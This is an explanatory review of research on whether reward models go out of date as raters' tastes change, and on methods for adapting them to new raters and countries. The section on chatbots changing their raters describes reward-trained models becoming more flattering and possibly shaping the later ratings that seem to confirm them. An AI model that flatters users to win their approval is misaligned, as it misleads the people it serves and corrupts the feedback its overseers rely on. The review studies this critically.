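No published study seems to have tested reward models against raters' choices from several years, the way Sanko and Fox tested travel models in Nagoya and Toronto. The closest study is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for which 530 PRISM participants returned in September 2025, almost two years after their first ratings.

Participants were using chatbots much more than before. The share who used them daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had dropped from 19% to 2%. Their stated preferences had changed much less. In 2023, each had written a short description of how an AI should behave. When they saw it again, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though this is a lenient test because people may be reluctant to disown what they wrote. Almost half edited the text, mostly lightly. The only theme that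 became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

Kirk and colleagues also trained two versions of a Llama model on the 2023 ratings and had the participants compare four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first answer.

| Model | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings and fitted to the participant's own | 31.8% |
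| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% |
| Original Llama model | 22.0% |
| Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt | 17.7% |

The old ratings were therefore still useful after two years. The researchers did not train a model on new ratings for comparison, so we cannot tell how much value the old ones had lost.

Answer length explains part of the result. The two models trained on PRISM wrote longer first answers than the original model (about 355 characters versus 306), and participants tended to choose longer answers. Adjusting for length greatly reduced the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings, but the personalised model kept a significant advantage. Much of the preference that lasted from 2023 may be a general preference for longer answers, which most datasets would have captured.

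PRISM-X contains over 67,000 judgements from 2025 by people whose 2023 ratings are also available, so researchers could run a better test by fitting the same reward model to both years. But the participants rated answers from 21 models in 2023 and from only a few versions of Llama in 2025. A drop in accuracy between the two years could therefore be due to the different answers as easily as to changes in the raters' preferences.

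### How quickly a music recommender ages

Streaming services have much longer records. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a Spotify study, used about 10,000 people's listening histories from 2015 to 2025. The researchers trained a model on the data up to the start of 2022 and tested how well it predicted what people played next. The score in the table is higher when the model ranked the track or podcast the person actually played closer to the top.

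| Time since training | Accuracy relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 97% |
| 1 month | 92% |
| 1 year | 88% |
| 3 years | 69% |

The model lost twice as much accuracy in the first month as in the next eleven. Lasting changes in taste are unlikely to happen that fast, and the paper also attributes the decline to seasons, changes in when and where people listen, and new releases. Someone who has liked the same band for ten years will play its new album, but a model trained before the album came out has no data on who plays it.

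This problem should affect reward models less, because they score the text of an answer and can therefore score answers written after they were trained. New topics and new uses of chatbots could still cause errors, but the recommender's 69% is a poor guide to how fast a reward model goes out of date.

### Discounting old comparisons

A developer who suspects that tastes have drifted can give older comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted this idea from earlier work on sequential decisions and applied it to direct preference optimisation. They multiply the loss for each comparison by

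weight = γ^age

where age is the number of time steps before the most recent data, and γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.95, a value they used in several tests, a comparison's weight falls to 0.60 after ten steps and 0.08 after 50. If tastes haven't changed, this wastes data. An estimate from 100 equally large steps would be only about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 39.

The drift in all their tests was artificial. One test shifted gradually from American survey answers to those from Brazil, Japan or Germany over 100 imaginary time steps. In another, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. In a third, the labels switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. These tests show that the method can follow a change, but not that human raters change in this way.

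On the survey data, the method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for ordinary training. With two reward models as labellers, the gain reached about 20 points when the switch came late and nearly all the labels changed, but the two methods performed about equally unless more than 70% of the labels changed. By contrast, the kidney participants reversed at most about a fifth of their answers on average, and some of those reversals were noise.

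Son and colleagues also tried including the time step in the prompt, but it made little difference. Both this approach and weighting data by age assume that time itself makes data unreliable. But if raters' preferences change because a new kind of chatbot appears, comparisons from just before its release may be outdated, while much older ones about topics such as arithmetic remain valid.

### PEARL: forgetting only what has changed

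Discounting everything old also discards preferences that haven't changed. Suppose a user who liked short answers starts to want detailed ones but cares about accuracy as much as before. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that would relearn only the taste for length. A small network chooses one of several answers for a user and keeps learning from the user's ratings. It also tracks how certain it is about different combinations of user and answer features. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the method increases its uncertainty only about the combination involved, and the network then tries more answers of that kind.

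They tested PEARL on PRISM ratings, again with simulated drift. After the initial training, they reversed all the ratings of some users, so that those users' favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Users reversed | Random choice | Never updated | Updated, always picks the top-scoring answer | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
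| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

The model that never updates did no better than random choice when half the users reversed their tastes, and worse than random when three-quarters did. This follows almost directly from the design, since the model's predictions are right for users who kept their tastes and systematically wrong for the rest. In the 50% case, ordinary updating raised the score by 0.060, and PEARL's additional features raised it by another 0.040. Keeping only the 1,000 most recent interactions worked poorly, scoring 0.560. When no users reversed their tastes, PEARL scored 0.681 and ordinary updating 0.684.

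The simulation doesn't match the argument for the method. A user who reverses every rating prefers false answers to true ones and confusing answers to clear ones, which rarely happens in practice. A fairer test would reverse one taste, such as the preference for short answers, and leave the others unchanged.

### When chatbots change their raters

Better chatbots may raise raters' standards. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, propose that people who watch an AI agent learn a game reward it at first for exploring, and later expect it to pursue the goal. In data from 50 people who gave continuous ratings for five to ten minutes per game, similar behaviour often received very different scores. This fits their hypothesis, but carelessness would produce the same pattern. They turn the ratings into comparisons between moments within the same five seconds, when a person's standards have had little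 time to change.

Training on side-by-side comparisons already partly protects reward models from changes in how strict raters are. A rater who becomes equally strict about every answer still makes the same choices, but a rater whose priorities change may choose differently. Someone who is used to accurate answers may stop noticing accuracy and start choosing by tone.

Better chatbots can also make a reward model look outdated when raters' tastes haven't changed. Suppose the better of two answers used to lead by one point of utility, so raters chose it 73% of the time. If all answers improve and the typical lead shrinks to 0.2 points, raters choose the better one only 55% of the time. The accuracy of a reward model that ranks every pair correctly would then fall from 73% to 55%, and a new model trained on current ratings could do no better.

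Using AI may also change what people want from it. In experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. To test for lasting changes, the researchers worked with OpenAI on an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot daily for a month. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the finding in its title on a three-week study. Both papers concern choices or comparisons between AI and people, and neither shows that using AI changes which of two chatbot answers someone prefers.

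If using chatbots changes what people prefer, reward models could influence the ratings that later seem to confirm them. In PRISM-X, the models trained on 2023 ratings were more flattering and acted more like a friend than the original Llama model, and participants gave higher ratings to answers with these traits. People who talk to such a chatbot every day might come to expect flattery and rate it even higher. If a developer then collected new ratings, the old reward model would still predict them well, partly because it had helped to shape them. Travel models have a weaker version of this problem, since a forecast of more driving can lead a city to build roads that encourage driving. To detect the effect, a developer could randomly assign people to chatbots trained with different reward models for several months, then ask them all to judge the same pairs of answers.

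## Which ways of adapting a reward model to new raters helped?

A developer whose reward model fits new raters badly can keep it, replace it or update it. Some methods change only the model's last set of weights, and others retrain all of them. A few leave the weights unchanged and give the model information about the new raters along with each question.

### Shared features, new weights

Suppose a network rates every answer on two features, detail and warmth, and each person weights them differently. Answer A has two more units of detail than answer B and one unit less warmth. A typical rater in the old pool gives detail a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 0.2, so A scores 0.8 points higher than B and the rater prefers it 69% of the time. For a new rater with weights of 0.1 and 1.0, A scores 0.8 points lower, and the rater prefers it 31% of the time. Changing the weights can therefore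 reverse a ranking, which changing the scale of the scores can't do.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call this a reward-feature model. Their network finds the features itself, often dozens of them, and the features have no names. With a dot for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, the model is

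P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(rater's weights) · (features of A − features of B))]

Fitting it takes four steps:

1. The developer collects comparisons from many raters, with an anonymous code that links each person's labels.
2. A computer adjusts the network and every rater's weights together, to minimise the sum of −log P over all the choices the raters made.
3. A new rater compares a few dozen pairs of answers. The network, now frozen, computes the features of each answer.
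4. The computer minimises the same sum over the new rater's choices alone, and changes only that rater's weights.

The last step is an ordinary logistic regression, like a planner's logit model with two options. It is quick and can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, but it can easily overfit. With 32 features and 10 comparisons, some set of weights will almost always predict all 10 choices correctly, and doubling those weights will improve the fit further. The developer has to add a penalty on large weights, stop training early or restrict the weights in some way.

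*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each person's feature weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. The model then can't represent a person's dislike of a feature unless the network has also learned its opposite, but it has fewer ways to fit noise.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use a second network instead of the regression. It estimates the new rater's preferences from their comparisons, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. The rater's weights then depend on how close this estimate is to each of several preference types that all raters share.

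### Simulated raters and real ones

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on 500 simulated new raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten comparisons per rater, the method predicted about 70% of the raters' other choices correctly. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve that model's predictions. This makes sense, because if half of the old raters like adverbs and half dislike them, counting adverbs doesn't help a model predict their pooled choices.

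The test was easier than adapting to real people because the simulated raters never contradicted themselves, which made each label more informative than a real person's would be. Barreto and colleagues also used eight or ten existing reward models as raters and held out one at a time. With 50 labels from the held-out rater, their method matched or beat the unadapted model in most cases. However, they kept only pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority, so the benefit would be smaller in ordinary use.

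Results for real people are less consistent. Lee and colleagues reran LoRe alongside their own method on the three data sources that Bose and colleagues had used. One of these, PersonalLLM, simulates people by mixing the scores of ten reward models, and the other two contain human judgements. The table gives accuracy for new raters.

| Data | Pooled model (Bose) | LoRe (Bose) | Pooled model (Lee) | LoRe (Lee) | Lee's method |
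|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

Each new rater supplied 9 labels for PersonalLLM and 50 for Reddit. For PRISM, each supplied about 4 in the first study and 10 in the second.

A ten-point gain on PRISM from four labels per person is surprisingly large, given that 50 labels per person gained only 2.4 points on Reddit. When Lee and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, it did slightly worse than the pooled model. But they retrained a small language model, whereas Bose and colleagues kept the features of an existing reward model. Lee and colleagues also had a rival method to promote. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a developer should probably expect a gain of one or two points.

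The models also had a problem with confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Lee and colleagues report the average loss per comparison, which is 0.693 for a coin flip. On PRISM, for old and new raters together, the pooled model's loss was 0.686, barely better than a coin flip, even though it was right 60% of the time. Their method reduced the loss to 0.635, though multiplying the pooled model's scores by a number below 1 might have achieved part of this reduction. On the Reddit data in the table, both models had a higher loss than a coin flip, at 0.728 and 0.720.

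### New people from the same pool

In all these tests on human data, the researchers split one pool of raters at random and treated one half as new. The 40 Reddit raters, for example, had all done the same job of judging summaries. The tests therefore show whether a model can adapt to another person from the same pool, which is easier than adapting to a different population. If nobody in the original pool cared about forms of address, the frozen network may have no feature for them, and new weights can't add one.

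Barreto and colleagues similarly assume in their theory that new users come from the population that supplied the raters. They prove a bound on how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss in that population. Reducing this gap to zero requires more raters, not just more labels from the same ones. Suppose the loss typically varies by 0.3 between one person's comparisons and by 0.1 between people. With 10,000 labels, the standard error of the average loss is about 0.010 if 100 raters each judge 100 pairs, and 0.004 if 1,000 raters each judge ten. One label per rater would minimize this error, but it is too little to learn anyone's individual weights.

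### Retraining on mild disagreements

Full fine-tuning lets every weight in the network change, so the network can learn new features too. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* starts from an existing reward model and trains a copy for each of seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It changes ordinary fine-tuning in two ways. First, it drops comparisons that the existing model already predicts well, such as those where the model gives the local rater's choice a probability of at least 70%. Then it gives each remaining comparison a weight:

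weight = exp[(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer) / temperature], up to a maximum of 1

At a temperature of 1, a comparison keeps 82% of its weight if the existing model scores the rejected answer 0.2 points higher than the chosen one, and only 14% if it scores it 2 points higher. Training therefore concentrates on mild disagreements, on the theory that strong ones are more often due to careless raters or broken answers. In one of the most extreme disagreements, an answer about slicing a cheesecake ended in stray computer code.

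The researchers tried this with two reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the newer Tülu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy for people held out of training, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training on the country's comparisons | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
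| Weights only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The filter alone was harmful because, at the setting used here, it kept only comparisons that the existing model had got wrong. Training on only these teaches the model to reverse its rankings, including the correct ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the OpenAssistant model's improvement. Judging by the reported accuracies, the fine-tuned model got right about 27% of the comparisons that the original had got wrong, and got wrong about 13% of those that the original had got right. In South Africa, fine-tuning made both models worse. Tülu 3 gained almost nothing from any version of the adaptation. It may already have been close to the best accuracy that PRISM's inconsistent ratings allow, or there may have been too little local data to improve it.

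The extra 1.3 points from filtering and weighting are uncertain. The reported percentages imply test sets of about 120 comparisons for Mexico and 460 for Chile, so chance could easily move Mexico's result by four or five points. The researchers tested on 15% of each country's participants, which is three or four people if a country has just over 20. The tuned filter setting was also the one that did best in a check on the test comparisons. If the remaining 85% of participants supplied comparisons at the same rate, the training sets had roughly 700 comparisons for Mexico and 2,600 for Chile.

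This test applies reward models to a new pool of raters, unlike the tests of shared features, because the two existing models had learned from other data. The researchers also compared the adapted OpenAssistant models with national survey answers that they hadn't used in training. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average score for Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada rose from 83.0 to 89.7, though Australia's fell slightly. The researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because the method had done less well there on PRISM, and this omission makes the average look better than it should.

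### Making old and new texts look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) covers the case where a developer has answers from the new setting but no labels for them. It trains a network with two outputs. One learns to predict preferences from the old labels. The other learns to predict whether a text comes from the old or the new setting, and training pushes the network towards features that make this hard to predict. If a clear English answer and a clear Korean answer have the same features, the old preference weights should work for both.

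Researchers in one study machine-translated comparisons from three Reddit forums into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Their method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, as high as a model trained on 13,000 to 20,000 labelled comparisons in each new language. But the labels in every language came from the same English-speaking voters, so the study tested adaptation to new languages, not to new raters.

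The theory behind the method has the same limitation. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on new texts is at most the error on old texts plus a term for how different the texts are, but their proof assumes that one true reward applies to both. If people in another country judged the same answers and reversed half of the choices, the second term would be zero because the texts are identical. The change could be detected only from the new raters' labels, not from the features.

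In another test, the method used ten labelled examples about safety and 130,000 unlabelled ones of the same kind. It scored 92.0%, while a model trained only on the ten labelled examples scored 84.5%. The improvement came from the unlabelled examples, not from other raters' preferences.

### Adapting without retraining

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives new raters' comparisons as input to a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The transformer then predicts those raters' next choices without any change to its weights.

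A simplified transformer will provably misjudge some new people, even with unlimited comparisons. It adds up the features of the chosen answers, subtracts those of the rejected ones and applies a fixed formula to the result. Suppose someone's weights on two features are 3 and 1. When two answers differ by one unit of only one feature, this person picks the answer with more of it 95% of the time for the first feature and 73% for the second. Those majorities have margins of 90 and 46 points, a ratio of about two to one, while the ratio of the weights is three to one. A fixed formula that is right for other people can't in general recover the correct ratio for this person.

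The problem is the fixed formula. A logistic regression on enough of the same choices would recover the weights of 3 and 1, so Sun and colleagues go too far when they say the choices contain too little information.

Adding response times, as Echenique and colleagues do, improved predictions for new raters in one experiment. The 42 participants chose between risky pairs of foods, and some of them were held out as a new group. Given 16 of the new group's choices, a small language model predicted other choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. The experiment didn't include a local model, such as a logistic regression fitted to the same 16 choices, which would have been easy to try because each option had only five features.

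In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) predict a person's choices without any labels from that person. They trained a separate Llama model for each of five countries (the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy) on the Community Alignment comparisons. The input includes the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics. For each training comparison, another language model wrote an explanation of the choice in terms of personality, culture, values, morals and beliefs about the world. Once trained, each model writes its own explanation before it predicts a choice.

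Dey and colleagues tested the models on PRISM and on a separate benchmark of personal preferences, and report a 5.19% improvement over the best baseline. If that is a relative gain, like their other headline figure, it would raise an accuracy of 65% to about 68%. PRISM's participants came from another platform, so this is a test across pools. But each model is local, trained on comparisons from its own country. The result is evidence that one pool's preferences help to predict another's in the same country, but we can learn little from it about how easily a developer can update an old reward model.

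### Did any method beat a local model?

In Nagoya, updating the old travel model improved it, but the updated model was never significantly better than one fitted only to the new trips. The table shows how close tests of reward models have come to making the same comparison.

| Method | Were the new raters from another pool? | Labels from new raters | Better than a local model with the same labels? |
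|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | No, simulated | 10 to 50 per person | Beat a refitted last layer |
| LoRe | No | 4 to 50 per person | Not tested |
| Variational reward factorization | No | 9 to 50 per person | Not tested |
| Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization | Yes | Roughly 700 to 2,600 per country | Not tested |
| Domain-invariant reward model | No, same judgements in translation | None | Matched a model with full labels |
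| In-context adaptation | No | 4 to 16 choices | Not tested |
| PALMs | Yes, for PRISM | None from the people tested | Does not apply |

The refitted last layer in the first row is only partly a local model, because its features came from a network trained on the old raters' labels. A fully local model would use a general language model that was never trained on anyone's preferences, with a final layer fitted only to the new raters' labels. This would take little compute, and comparing the two models would show whether the old raters' labels added anything beyond what the language model had already learned from ordinary text.

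Sharing reward features resembles joint estimation in transport research, although the parallel is an inference. Both fit one model to many people and let some parameters differ. Joint estimation usually lets only the constants and the scale differ, while a reward-feature model lets every weight differ. The new raters share the old raters' features, which correspond to a planner's variables, but get their own weights, which correspond to taste coefficients. By this analogy, sharing features should help when the new raters care about the same things as the old raters to different degrees, and fail when they care about something else.

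Fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the old weights resembles Bayesian updating, and is mathematically the same if the penalty on each weight is its squared change divided by twice the variance of the old estimate. Stopping training early has a similar effect. The risk is the same as in Nagoya, where a large old survey made the outdated coefficients look too certain.

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization gives a new comparison less weight when it strongly contradicts the old model. The planners' combined estimator does the opposite, giving new data more weight when they differ a lot from the old. Each can be right, because a large gap between two averages over hundreds of trips is unlikely to be an accident, whereas a single odd comparison may well be one. But if hundreds of raters in a country contradict the old model in the same way, reducing the weight of each comparison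 separately discards good evidence. A developer could check whether strong disagreements recur across raters before giving them less weight.

### How many labels are enough?

In Nagoya, a local model usually became the best choice once the planner had 300 to 500 new trips. That threshold doesn't carry over to a fully fine-tuned network. It came from a model with eight parameters, each of which lowers the log-likelihood of a new sample of the same size by about half a point. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 labels, the same rule gives an absurd loss of 4 million points on every new comparison. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a great deal about language, and a short training run changes them only a little, so the number of weights is almost useless for predicting how many labels the network needs. Finding that out requires testing it with different numbers of labels.

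The rule is more useful when a developer freezes the network and refits only its last weights. Fitting 32 weights without a penalty lowers log-likelihood by about 16/n per new comparison, where n is the number of labels.

| Labels | Cost of fitting 32 weights, per comparison |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 |

For comparison, a model that always gives the answer it favors a 73% chance, and is right 73% of the time, beats a coin flip by 0.11 per comparison. Fitting noise would lose more than that entire gain with 100 labels, and a little over a third of it with 400. So unrestricted refitting might again begin to help at roughly a few hundred labels. At Nagoya's ratio of trips to parameters, 32 weights would need 1,200 to 2,000 labels.

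A developer can easily collect 2,000 labels from a country, but few people will compare 400 pairs of answers to personalise a chatbot. A method for adapting to individuals therefore has to keep each person's weights close to other people's, as penalties and LoRe's restrictions do. This limits the harm from noise, but also how well the model can fit someone unusual.

### Does adapting to a group stereotype its members?

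A reward model for Mexico assigns everyone there the same preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* acknowledges that this can hide minorities within a country and encourage the idea that a culture has a fixed essence. Its comparisons are all in English, so a model for Mexico or Israel may miss what people want in Spanish or Hebrew.

Training makes the problem worse because it exaggerates majority preferences. If 60% of people in a country prefer formal answers, the other 40% may hardly ever see an informal one, even if the reward model measured the country's preferences perfectly.

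PALMs may reproduce stereotypes. For each training comparison, a language model invents a psychological explanation of why a person with a certain ethnicity, age and education made a choice. Dey and colleagues describe these explanations as plausible, not as facts about anyone's mind, but a plausible explanation of why an older Indian woman prefers a polite answer may simply be a stereotype about older Indian women. The trained model then writes similar explanations for people about whom it has only demographic information.

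One reply is that a single model for everyone also treats people as members of a group, the pool that supplied the labels. If 55% of that pool prefers informal answers, the pooled model fails 60% of the people in the country above, while the adapted one fails 40%. This is a good argument for adapting if the group model is more accurate for the group, but it may not be. Dey and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they matched survey answers about personality, culture, values and morality. CultureLLM, which was trained on cultural survey data, scored 0.480 for the United States and 0.452 for India, while an ordinary Llama model scored 0.522 and 0.490. They suggest that training on survey answers can narrow the range of views a model represents.

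Another reply is that a chatbot could start with the average weights for a user's country and adjust them towards the user's own as the user rates answers. Shared-feature models make this simple, and they can work without the country if the user rates a few dozen pairs. But the user still gets the stereotype at first, and someone who never rates anything keeps it. Asking people whether they want formal or informal answers would often be easier than inferring it from their nationality.

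*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* presents its weighting as a safeguard that dampens extreme preferences, which could entrench bias. But the method measures how extreme a preference is by its distance from the existing model, so it discounts people most when they differ most from earlier raters. In one example, a Canadian rater gave 92 out of 100 to an answer that declined to judge whether Nietzsche was wrong, and 52 to one that discussed the debate. The method cut that comparison's weight to a quarter. The researchers say that discounting such cases keeps the model from learning to be overly cautious. That may make a better chatbot, but it reduces the influence of this rater's clear preference for the cautious answer.

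Average accuracy for a country doesn't show how many people's preferences the country's model predicts less accurately than the pooled model does. A developer could calculate each held-out person's accuracy under both models and report how many people's accuracy fell. If accuracy rises by three points on average but falls for a third of the people, the developer should find out what those people have in common before using the country's model for everyone.
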